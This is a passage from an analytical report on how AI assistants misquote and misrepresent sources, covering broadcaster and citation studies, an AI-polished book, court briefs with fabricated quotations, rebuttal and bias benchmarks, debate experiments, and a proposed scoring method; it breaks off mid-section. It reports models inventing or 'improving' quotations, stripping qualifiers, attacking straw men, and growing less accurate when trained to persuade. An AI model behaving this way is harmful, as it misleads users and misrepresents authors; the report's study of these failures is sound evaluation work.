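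Assistants also attributed opinions to sources that had only reported them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the "critics" who say that Orbán has undermined democratic institutions, although SVT had not expressed that view.

### How often the journalists found errors

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) evaluates more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected the answers in May and June 2025. Every broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and some added their own. Most prompts asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and the broadcaster's journalists then rated the answers.

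A significant problem of some kind appeared in 45% of the answers to the shared questions. That widely reported figure is a poor measure of quotation errors, because the most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which included missing links and links to pages that did not support the claim. Gemini had a sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had one in less than 25%.

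According to the chapter on direct quotations, 1,053 of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant error in at least one quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Across all answers, including those without quotations, the rate was roughly 5%.

These rates are per answer, so an answer with five quotations counts once however many of them are wrong. If the errors were spread over answers with several quotations, the rate per quotation must be lower than 12%, but the report doesn't include the number of quotations. The 12% is therefore not directly comparable with the 8.0% of quotations in medical articles that contain a major error.

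Journalists probably contributed to some of the errors. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called American tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". ChatGPT quoted him as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only the one word, and a Canadian evaluator thought ChatGPT's version came from these reports.

The raters were not neutral, since they worked for the organizations whose reporting they were checking. When it announced the results, the EBU (2025) also said that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The raters' lack of neutrality is a bigger concern for the ratings of context and tone than for those of quotations, which a journalist can check against the original text.

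No later round seems to have appeared. The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. The assistants have changed a great deal since the BBC's tests, in which ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. By then, the share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, but the EBU gives no such comparison for quotations.

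### Stripped qualifiers and reversed claims

A larger and more recent study, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), also covers paraphrases. In March and April 2026, the researchers put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search. The questions came from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities on subjects such as law, programming and cooking. The researchers then downloaded the pages the models cited. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, compared 761,495 cited passages with those pages and rated each passage on a five-level scale.

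| Level | What the judge found | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty, a narrower scope or less detail | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but the claim belongs to another context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

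Seo and colleagues report that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, but they count only misattributed and fabricated citations. They exclude amplified and contradicted claims because a reader who opens the cited page can find those claims there in some form, but can't verify a misattributed or fabricated one. Yet an author who wrote that a treatment "may" help has good reason to object to an answer that says it does, and even better reason to object to one that says it doesn't. Including amplified and contradicted claims brings the total to 38.8%.

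Critiquing a pasted text most resembles the cases in which the model had relevant material to work from. Of the passages that were not fabricated, 9.5% were amplified and 1.4% were contradicted. Stripped qualifiers therefore seem much more common than reversals, which fits the experiments on summaries. However, the judge also used "amplified" when an answer added a specific number or an extra step that changed the claim, so the 9.5% includes more than stripped qualifiers.

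"Fabricated" has a looser meaning here than in the toolkit, because it can apply to a claim that is true, or even follows from the cited page, but doesn't appear on it. For example, GPT-5 cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for a statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The CDC page doesn't give that percentage, but it follows from the page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so calculating it was a fair use of the source. Seo and colleagues are right, however, that GPT-5 shouldn't have credited the CDC with the rest of the sentence, which calls death a "trivially narrow standard" for significant illness.

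The rate of misattributed and fabricated passages ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini, but this ranking may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the passages. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity models, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which could include a sentence the model was not attributing to the source. For Claude, they used a field called "cited_text", and their example of a faithful Claude citation repeats a fitness company's blog almost word for word. If that field holds the source's words instead of the model's, Claude would score well almost regardless of what it wrote.

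Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem and gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps. Perplexity's reasoning model had a rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the version with reasoning did slightly worse, at 42.6% compared with 40.5% without it.

The main weaknesses are probably the missing sources and the choice of questions, rather than the judge model. The researchers could not download the pages behind 37% of the citations, and none of the questions called for a rebuttal. The models were searching for facts to answer a question, which did not particularly require them to consider what a page's author was arguing. The judge model's labels agreed closely with those of three human annotators on a sample of 200 passages, with a kappa of 0.86.

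### A book with 26 bad quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. A week later, the *New York Times* reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. One was attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up.

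Rosenbaum used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine the language. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations without a source, were easy to catch. But according to Rosenbaum, the AI also "fixed" some quotations to supposedly improve them, and some errors remained because they read well.

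This explanation comes from the person responsible for the book, and it leaves unclear how many of the 26 were altered and how many were invented. But it is plausible, because Perplexity's version of the union leader's complaint looks like the same kind of polishing. People who write their own rebuttals may face a similar risk, because a model asked to tighten their prose may also tighten the words they quote. A critic who copied every quotation correctly could then publish wrong ones.

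An error rate can't be calculated from the 26 cases because the total number of quotations in the book is unknown. The book has more than 400 citations, but many of them support a fact and involve no quotation.

### Court filings that misquote real judgments

Lawyers have cited many cases that AI invented, and a court can expose those by looking them up. False quotations attributed to real judgments are harder to notice, because the citation leads to a real case.

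Brinsa describes one such filing in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. It was a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. A lawyer for the plaintiffs had used Perplexity to help draft and condense the brief's arguments. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

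The correction replaced the fabricated quotations with paraphrases that were just as wrong about what the judges had decided. These errors were harder to find because a reader no longer had exact words to search for. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. A user who tells a model to remove any quotation it can't verify could similarly get paraphrases that repeat the same misreading.

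Brinsa also reports that the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that a federal prosecutor had filed a pleading with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. The prosecutor then told the court that the pleading was a draft filed by mistake, and did not disclose that the errors came from an AI platform.

Cases like these show that such errors reach courts and bookshops, but not how often. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs quote every judgment correctly, or how many contain errors that went unnoticed. Detection also depends on who reads the text. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check a brief, as a reporter did to check a book about truth, but if a user requests a rebuttal in a private chat, nobody who reads it may know the original.

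The writing also had a different purpose. Lawyers mostly cite judgments to support their own side, so a convenient error makes the judgment more favorable than it was, whereas in a rebuttal it would make the author easier to refute. A model that adjusts sources to fit the user's argument could make both kinds of error, but we can't tell from the court cases whether this happened. The model may instead have written what such judgments usually contain.

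### Why exact matching misses selective quotation

A program can search the original text for every quotation in a critique. If the user has pasted in the whole text, this will catch nearly all invented quotations and most altered ones. It will also flag some legitimate quotations, such as those that have been translated or have a word changed in brackets to fit the grammar.

The search would not have caught ChatGPT's mistake about the minerals deal, because the words "balanced and fair" were in the source, next to the name of the person who said them. It would have found nothing to check in the corrected Delaware brief. It also can't catch selective quotation, such as the misleading use of "customers will stay away" from the parking essay. A checker has to read the surrounding sentences and compare the impression the quotation gives with what the passage means. People can disagree about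 the result of that comparison, unlike the result of a text search.

Neither of the large studies measured selective quotation. The EBU's journalists checked whether quotations matched the source and were attributed to the right speaker. A misleading but exact quotation would pass both tests. It could count only as a problem of context, a category in which 14% of answers had a significant problem of any kind. *Verified Misguidance* told its judge model that citing "one valid aspect of a multi-faceted source is acceptable". That rule is sensible for factual questions, but under it a critique that reported only the example of the cousin's town could count as fully supported.

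Public scandals are an even worse guide to selective quotation, because errors that are easy to prove are more likely to become scandals. The *New York Times* could report that Swisher never said the words in Rosenbaum's book. If the book had quoted her exactly but unfairly, the story would have been a dispute about interpretation and probably wouldn't have made the front page.

Nearly all of these errors arose while a model was answering a question or helping with a draft, often with the source on the web. A model that has the essay in its prompt can copy the words, so invented quotations should be rarer in requested rebuttals than in these examples. But a model can still make a false criticism while quoting accurately, as Claude did in the air-quality review.

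## Benchmarks of rebuttal and of even-handedness

Researchers have been collecting machine-written rebuttals for years, so much of the material needed to test whether models represent authors faithfully already exists. But their benchmarks score how well a reply argues, and a reply can argue well against a claim the author never made. AI companies test for political bias by comparing how a model treats opposing sides. These tests come closer to measuring fairness, but they don't check the model's account of either side against a text.

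### What counterargument benchmarks reward

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest collections, combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks. In two of them, a model writes a counterargument to a post from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it.

The automatic score for these tasks, BERTScore, measures how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference reply. If the person who wrote the reference attacked a straw man, a model scores higher by attacking the same one. The score also separates models poorly. On one of the two tasks, every result fell between 0.777 and 0.825, whether or not the model had been trained on it.

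Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores are unreliable for generated text, so they also had three people rate replies to 50 posts on a five-point scale. The raters judged argumentativeness (whether the reply is an argument), countering (whether it opposes the post) and relevance. Relevance meant covering the key phrases and evidence that the model received along with the post, not responding to what the author wrote.

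In the example in the raters' instructions, a post argues that quoting a constitutional amendment can't settle a discussion about what the law should be. The key phrases include "bad faith" and "heretical views", and the evidence concerns hypochondriacs, the Catholic Church and Jean-Paul Sartre. A reply that mentioned heretics would count as relevant by this definition, even if it strayed far from the author's argument.

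The reply in the example also misses part of the post. It says the amendments are a valid argument because anyone who wants to change the law has to change them. But the author had denied only that the amendments decide what the law should be, and had already granted that existing law affects how hard a change would be. The three questions put to raters gave them no way to record this omission.

In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) tested whether searching the web for evidence improves a model's counterarguments. Raters scored the counterarguments on a three-point scale for opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness, and generally judged them better when the model had searched the web.

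Suppose a model answers the parking essay like this:

> The essayist wants everyone who parks downtown to pay, whatever happens to the shops. But a shoe shop or a hardware store depends on people who drive in for one purchase. Many of those drivers will go to the mall instead, where parking is free, and a shop that loses its regular customers for a year may never reopen.

The reply's first sentence is a straw man. The table shows how the reply could still do well on all eight criteria, the first three of which come from *ArgBench*.

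| Criterion | Why the straw man could score well |
|---|---|
| Argumentativeness | It states a view and gives reasons |
| Countering | It opposes the charge from start to finish |
| Relevance | It can include whatever phrases the model received, such as "free parking" |
| Opposition | It makes no concessions |
| Relatedness | It has the same subject as the essay and much of the same vocabulary |
| Specificity | It concentrates on one harm and names the kinds of shop at risk |
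| Factuality | What it says about shoppers may well be true |
| Persuasiveness | Its target has no trial and no exemption, so it is easy to refute |

An accurate reply would have to mention the trial and then argue, for example, that some shops could close before the year was over. This critique would be better, but it might score lower for opposition because it involves admitting that the essayist thought about the shops. Raters in both studies saw the text being criticized, so a careful rater could still give the straw man a lower score, but the criteria don't require it.

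The raters in the 2025 study seem to have valued an appearance of fairness. On controversial topics, models often began by acknowledging the other side's position, and raters scored these replies higher than ones that went straight to the facts. Nobody reports checking whether the acknowledgments were accurate. Using judge models won't necessarily fix this, because they had the same criteria as the human raters and gave largely similar ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.82.

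People's own counterarguments ranked last in that study, but this is weak evidence that models argue better, because a language model had condensed the Reddit replies and the researchers had then edited them down to three sentences. The posts went through the same process, which limits what the dataset could show about fidelity. In the published example, the original poster asks why Mexican immigrants deserve more compassion than poor people in the rest of the world. The final version keeps the poster's argument about the cost of benefits but drops this comparison. If a model answers the final version without addressing the comparison, the poster might feel misunderstood, but the omission isn't the model's error.

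*ArgBench* includes a task related to straw men, in which the model matches a sentence to one of 13 fallacies. One of these is the "fallacy of extension", which means attacking an exaggerated version of an opponent's position. In a breakdown of three models, the best F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) across all 13 fallacies was 0.514. But the model sees only the sentence, and as Aikin and Casey observed, nobody can detect a misrepresentation without knowing what the other side said.

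### Opposing views in long essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied longer arguments. It compared 1,487 human essays from debates in the *New York Times* and *Boston Review* with 23,381 essays by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the basic version, a model received only the debate question, so it had to invent any opponents it answered.

On yes-or-no questions in the *Times* debates, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

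They also gave less space to opposing views in those debates. A judge model labelled each paragraph by its role in the argument, such as support, concession or rebuttal. People followed one rebuttal paragraph with another 21.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for models. Models went straight from rebuttal to a proposal 36.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for people. The pattern isn't general, however, because in the longer *Boston Review* essays models continued a rebuttal more often than people did, by 52.0% to 32.4%. The labels are also not very reliable. On a sample of 83 paragraphs, the judge's labels exactly matched those agreed by two of the researchers just 51.3% of the time.

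The models tended to reuse the same reasons on both sides of a question. In 26 debates, pairs of model essays with strong opposing positions shared 12.7% of their supporting arguments, about twice the 6.5% for pairs of human essays. For instance, the argument that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work appeared in model essays both for and against applying Western child labor standards in developing countries. Most of these matches were loose, and the overlap was below 1% for both models and people when the researchers counted only equivalent arguments.

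*Argument Collapse* measures variety, not accuracy, and sharing a reason with the other side isn't a mistake. The result matters for critiques because a model that relies on a few reasons might attribute one of them to an author who gave a different one. Automatic scoring could make this worse. The researchers tested six evaluators, including reward models and judge models, and all six tended to prefer essays with a common main argument over essays with a unique one. An evaluator with this preference might reward a critic for replacing an author's unusual argument with a familiar one, though the study didn't test that.

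### Verified quotations in debate

The debate experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did include an automatic check on quotations. They tested whether a judge can find the truth by listening to two experts who disagree. The experts were two copies of a model that had read a science-fiction story. Each argued for a different answer to a question about it, usually for three rounds, and a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers.

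When a debater marked words as a quotation, a program searched the story for them and labelled the quotation verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, so these figures are dated, but the same check would work with any model.

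It helped by making invented quotations easy to spot. When the debaters could argue but not quote, a model judge was less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge did best when the debaters could only quote, so their own arguments, which nobody verified, helped the side that was wrong.

Like any search for exact matches, the check can't detect selective quotation, which is what a debater arguing for a wrong answer needs most. The verified label might even mislead readers into thinking that the critic has represented the author fairly.

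Debate relies on opponents to supply missing context, which they often did badly. When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing quotations poorly. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

When a user asks for a rebuttal, nobody in the conversation speaks for the author. This is closer to consultancy, which the same experiments also tested, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can only ask it questions. With a consultant, human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%, both well below their results with debates.

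### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, mostly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more when arguing for the right answer. Consultants improved more when arguing for the wrong answer, and their judges became less accurate.

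These results measure whether the judge reached the right answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of the models' claims. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

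The methods worked by getting models to find and use information strategically. This could reduce accuracy because a reply with more factual claims has more chances to be wrong, and the model may choose claims for their effect. A model writing a persuasive rebuttal could likewise include more statements about the author and choose them because they are easy to attack. But the claims in this study were about political issues, not about what somebody had written, so the study is only indirect evidence about how accurately models attribute views to authors.

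A rebuttal can be persuasive because it is right, and neither study shows that persuasion requires inaccuracy. The danger, as in preference training, is rewarding persuasiveness without checking the source.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Another way to test for fairness is to make the same request on behalf of two opposing sides and compare the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, most of them from American politics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave three scores:

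- **Even-handedness:** whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats or "although" statements.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of replies, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Most leading models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

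The comparison between companies is rough because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can make a considerable difference.

Anthropic also tried other judge models. On individual pairs, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 about even-handedness 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. In a sample of 250 prompts covered in the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 accepted some pairs that Claude marked as uneven. In some of these, one reply was polite but said only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. In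 others, one side got a clearer and better-supported argument.

Claude's stricter reading seems closer to the test's purpose, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about complexity hasn't been treated equally. But agreement between graders can't show that the replies are accurate, because none of the three scores measures accuracy.

The test only requires comparing two replies, which is much easier than deciding what an accurate statement of a political position would be, and a model can do it thousands of times. Anthropic has published the prompts and the grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test or change it. The test also detects when a model refuses to state one side's case or states it in a single sentence. Such a model is unlikely to represent an author on that side fairly. Llama 4's score shows that the test can find such differences.

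### Why equal treatment is not enough

A model can treat two sides equally while misrepresenting both. Suppose it writes one essay saying that supporters of parking charges want to force cars out of the city, and another saying that opponents think drivers should never pay for anything. If the essays are equally long, detailed and confident, they could get the highest score for even-handedness.

Accurate summaries can also be unequal. If one op-ed cites ten studies and another cites only an anecdote, an accurate summary of the first will contain more evidence. A model could even out the pair by playing down the studies or by adding evidence that the second op-ed doesn't contain, but either change would make a summary less accurate. The score for opposing perspectives doesn't measure accuracy either, because it counts a sentence that begins "Supporters would reply" as an acknowledgment whether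 or not supporters would say what follows.

Beyond equal treatment, Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways "that side would recognize and support". People who hold a view are the natural judges of that, but in this test a model does the grading. *ArgBench* and the 2025 study of counterarguments used hired raters, although every ChangeMyView post has an author who could say whether a reply had understood it. But ratings from people who hold a view would share the weakness of Rapoport's first rule, since they may prefer a steelman to an accurate description.

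Even their approval would not show whether a model had represented a particular author fairly. A view held by millions of people has no single text, so a summary of it can be fair if it covers the common reasons for holding it. But a critic of an op-ed has to report its author's reasons, however unusual.

In *Argument Collapse*, researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone, asked it to write the essay as that writer would, and then looked for the writer's actual supporting arguments in the models' essays. In 16 debates with 62 human writers, the models closely matched only 44% to 47% of those arguments, even counting essays written as other people who shared the same main argument. Given only the debate question, they matched 37% to 44%, so knowing the writer's position and background helped only a little. A model with the op-ed in its prompt doesn't have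 to guess the author's reasons, but if it falls back on what people with that view usually say, it will get many of them wrong.

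## How to measure fair representation

A test of fair representation has to compare each critique with the text it criticizes, which the benchmarks of rebuttal and political bias don't do. Research on peer review, search assistants and sycophancy has produced most of the parts such a test would need. This section proposes a full procedure, including some steps that don't come from that research.

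### The procedure

1. List every attribution in the critique, including any that a question or objection implies, such as "What about disabled drivers?"
2. Search the original text for the words of each quotation.
3. Read each quotation in context and decide whether it gives a false impression of the passage.
4. Grade each paraphrase as faithful, missing a qualifier, reversed, or absent from the text.
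5. Check whether the critique answers the author's main argument.
6. Make the request in neutral, hostile and friendly wording, several times each, and compare the results.
7. Ask authors whether they accept the critique's account of what they wrote.

The ReviewScore study of human peer reviews supports checking a critique one premise at a time. Ryu and colleagues had a model break each reasoned criticism into its premises, including unstated ones. People and judge models then chose whether to check each premise against the paper, general knowledge or another publication, and rated whether it was true. Most premises that need checking against the paper are attributions.

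The judge models agreed with people much more closely when judging individual premises than when judging whole criticisms. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines the share of a judge's flags that are right (precision) with the share of real errors it flags (recall). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.137 when it rated whole criticisms and 0.466 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the premises.

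Searching for quotations is simple, and Khan and colleagues automated it in their debate experiments. Judge models have graded paraphrases in several studies, including FaithConflict. A test of critiques could adapt the five-level source scale from *Verified Misguidance*.

Researchers have done much less work on checking whether quotations are faithful to their context. A test could show a judge only the critic's sentence containing the quotation, ask what it implies about the essay, and compare the answer with the paragraph the quotation came from. Checking whether a critique answers the essay's main argument is also largely untried. Several readers could identify that argument before seeing any critique, and the test could skip this check for essays on which they disagree.

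Sycophancy researchers routinely vary the request and compare the verdicts that models give. Comparing the views that models attribute to authors would be new. The AAAI conference surveyed authors about AI reviews of their papers but did not ask whether the reviews described the papers accurately.

### Scoring a hostile critique

Suppose a user pastes in the parking essay and writes, "Tear this apart." The model's rebuttal contains 12 attributions, 4 of them quotations and 8 paraphrases.

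| Attribution in the rebuttal | Compared with the essay | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The essayist says "The money would be welcome too" | Exact words, fair in context | Yes |
| The essayist says of a cousin's town that "its roads are now excellent" | Exact words, fair in context | Yes |
| Even the essayist concedes that "customers will stay away" | Exact words, but they describe the shopkeepers' fear | No |
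| The essayist says "a price would force them" to park farther out | The essay has "persuade some of them" | No |
| Drivers looking for a space add to traffic | Matches | Yes |
| Disabled drivers would park free | Matches | Yes |
| The essay's evidence about roads comes from a cousin's town | Matches | Yes |
| The charge would begin with a one-year trial | Matches | Yes |
| Shopkeepers are worried about losing customers | Matches | Yes |
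| The city would charge for parking downtown | Leaves out the 85% threshold | No |
| Drivers who now circle would come by bus | Leaves out "some", and the option of parking farther out | No |
| The city would keep the charge even if shops lost sales | The essayist would end it | No |

Three of the four quotations are verbatim, so a text search alone would score them at 75%. One of those three is misleading in context, so only two quotations are faithful. Five of the eight paraphrases are faithful, two lack a qualifier and one reverses the essayist's position. In total, seven of the twelve quotations and paraphrases are faithful, which gives a fidelity score of 58%.

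Another user pastes in the same essay and asks, "What are the strengths and weaknesses of this?" The model's critique also contains 12 attributions, and 11 are faithful. The only unfaithful one again omits the word "some". Fidelity is 92%, and the gap between the two requests is 33 percentage points.

One pair of critiques can't establish that hostility caused the gap. With counts this small, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time, even if the attributions were independent. They probably aren't, since one misreading of the trial may produce two wrong attributions. A better test would need many essays and several critiques of each, and it should estimate uncertainty across essays rather than across attributions.

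The percentage also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. A missing "some" lowers it as much as a reversed position does, though only the reversal would let the critic object that the charge could ruin the shops for good. A test should report how many attributions fail in each way, and how many objections depend on a failed attribution. It should also report the number of failures per critique, because a model can raise its percentage by padding. If the hostile rebuttal added 12 trivial but accurate statements about the essay, its fidelity would rise to 19/24, or 79%, with the same five mistakes.

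The direction of the mistakes matters too. Suppose a friendly request also produces five unfaithful attributions out of 12, all of which make the essay look better than it is. The hostile and friendly critiques would both score 58%, so the gap between them would be zero, even though the two users would get very different ideas of the essay. Marking each mistake as hostile, flattering or neither would show the difference.

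A separate score should record whether the critique answers the main argument. The hostile rebuttal mentions traffic, but it fails this check if all its objections concern the cousin's town and the shops.

### Two rubrics for weak arguments

Graders also need a rule for what to do when an author argues badly. Two published rubrics give different answers.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) had models restate arguments as lists of premises leading to a conclusion. A judge model then compared pairs of restatements. It was instructed that a faithful restatement captures the argument with "any logical gaps, non-sequiturs, or fallacious reasoning patterns", and to penalize restatements that repair the author's logic. A human expert checked 120 of the judge's comparisons and agreed with 89.2% of them.

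ReviewScore, an earlier project with the same lead author, uses a more generous rubric. Its judge should keep the author's intended meaning but "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". The "author" here is the peer reviewer. That makes sense for ReviewScore, which tries to identify misinformed reviewers and shouldn't label someone misinformed because it read their criticism carelessly. A test of critiques has to protect the criticized author from misreading instead.

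The 2026 study uses both rubrics. The instructions for the judge that approves drafts use the generous wording, and the instructions for the final comparison use the strict wording. A draft could pass the first judge by choosing a generous reading and then lose the comparison for doing so.

Suppose one of the 11 faithful attributions in the neutral critique was "The essayist offers a cousin's town as an example of what a city can do with parking money." The essayist writes only that the town began charging for parking and that its roads are now excellent. Under the generous rubric, the attribution is a sensible reading of an unclear passage, and the critique keeps its score of 11/12. A strict grader could object that the essayist seems to infer that the charge produced the roads, and that calling the town an example hides this weak inference. The score would then fall to 10/12, or 83%, and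 the gap between the neutral and hostile requests would shrink from 33 percentage points to 25.

The strict rubric is the better default for attributions, because a user who asks what is wrong with an essay needs to hear about its bad inferences. But graders shouldn't have to choose the worst reading. If the wording allows two readings, either should count as faithful. If careful graders disagree about whether the wording allows both, the results can include a score for each judgment.

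Repairing an argument can even make it easier to attack. In one argument from the 2026 dataset, the author claims that abortion is no different from contraception because both prevent the development of a potential human being, so a society that allows one should allow the other. The first restatement made this logically valid by adding a general rule about anything that prevents such development. The judge rejected the restatement because the rule would also cover abstinence, which the author clearly didn't have in mind. A critic who attributed that rule to the author could easily refute it by pointing to abstinence.

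The software that ReviewScore used to restate criticisms seems especially prone to this, because it requires every restatement to be logically valid. In the 2026 study, Ryu and colleagues applied it to ordinary arguments, and GPT-5.2 classified 80.6% of the inductive ones, which generalize from observations, as wrongly turned into deductive ones.

### Can judge models do the grading?

People could grade a few dozen critiques by hand, but comparing many models under three kinds of request would take thousands of judgments. Judge models could make most of those judgments if they can recognize a false attribution.

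Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluPeer* by planting errors in human peer reviews. A language model rewrote individual sentences to introduce a specific kind of mistake, such as a wrong number, an overgeneralization or an exaggeration. Judges then had to tell altered text from unaltered text by checking it against the reviewed paper. The dataset covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews.

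GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.68 for whole reviews and 0.71 for single sentences, but it was much better at telling altered from unaltered text in single sentences. The published figures imply that about half of the reviews contained a planted error, so a judge that flagged every review would score 0.67, almost as high as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the altered reviews but also flagged roughly 73% of the unaltered ones. For single sentences, it caught 73% of the errors and flagged only about 16% of the unaltered sentences. Like the ReviewScore results, this favors grading one attribution at a time.

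Training Qwen3-32B on the planted errors greatly improved its scores, to 0.90 for reviews and 0.91 for sentences. Untrained models were also poor at naming the type of error. They did worse with exaggerations and distorted meanings than with wrong names and numbers, so they may struggle to detect straw men.

Lin and colleagues also tested the trained judge on real mistakes. Annotators found 20 in 1,161 reviews from a machine-learning conference, and the judge flagged all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, about 250 of the judge's flags were false and only about 7% were right. Such a judge could help people decide what to read first, but its raw count of flags would greatly overstate the number of mistakes.

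Some false alarms occurred when a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the judge attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer. The same could happen to a critic of the parking essay who accurately reports its claim that the cousin's town has "excellent" roads.

### What a score of 50% on PeerReview Bench means

Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench so that a judge model could replace the scientists who rated criticisms in their study. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest F1 of any single model, at about 51%. A complete reviewing system built on GPT-5.4 reached 59%.

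Precision is the share of a model's criticisms that the judge considers correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the model also raised. Opus 4.5 had 75% precision and 38% recall. These scores don't measure the judge's accuracy, and they provide little evidence about fidelity. A model can have low recall just because it noticed different problems, as people do. In the original study, a human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that another reviewer of the same paper made.

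On 908 criticisms that two experts had rated, the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the experts about correctness 87.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But the experts accepted most of the criticisms, so a judge that accepted everything would also agree with them most of the time. To test fidelity, we need to know how often the judge notices bad criticisms. Kim and colleagues say the judge's failings include being too lenient toward technically detailed criticisms.

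Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, partly because people may be answering a different question from the model. In one ReviewScore example, a reviewer wrote that a method uses the prompt "let's do this step by step". Claude Sonnet 4 rated this as probably false because the paper's prompt says "think" instead of "do this". All three human annotators rated it as definitely true, and Ryu and colleagues recorded the disagreement as the model's mistake. Both ratings were defensible, because the reviewer described the method correctly but misquoted the prompt. Test instructions need to specify whether graders, human or model, are checking the description of the method or the wording of the quotation.

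### Six judges that agreed and were wrong

Using several judge models doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analyzes a competition in which models debated simulated users. In one debate, the user argued that photographs from space show the Earth isn't flat. GPT-4.1, which was supposed to challenge the user, remarked that some people consider photographs insufficient proof, and then offered more evidence that the Earth is round.

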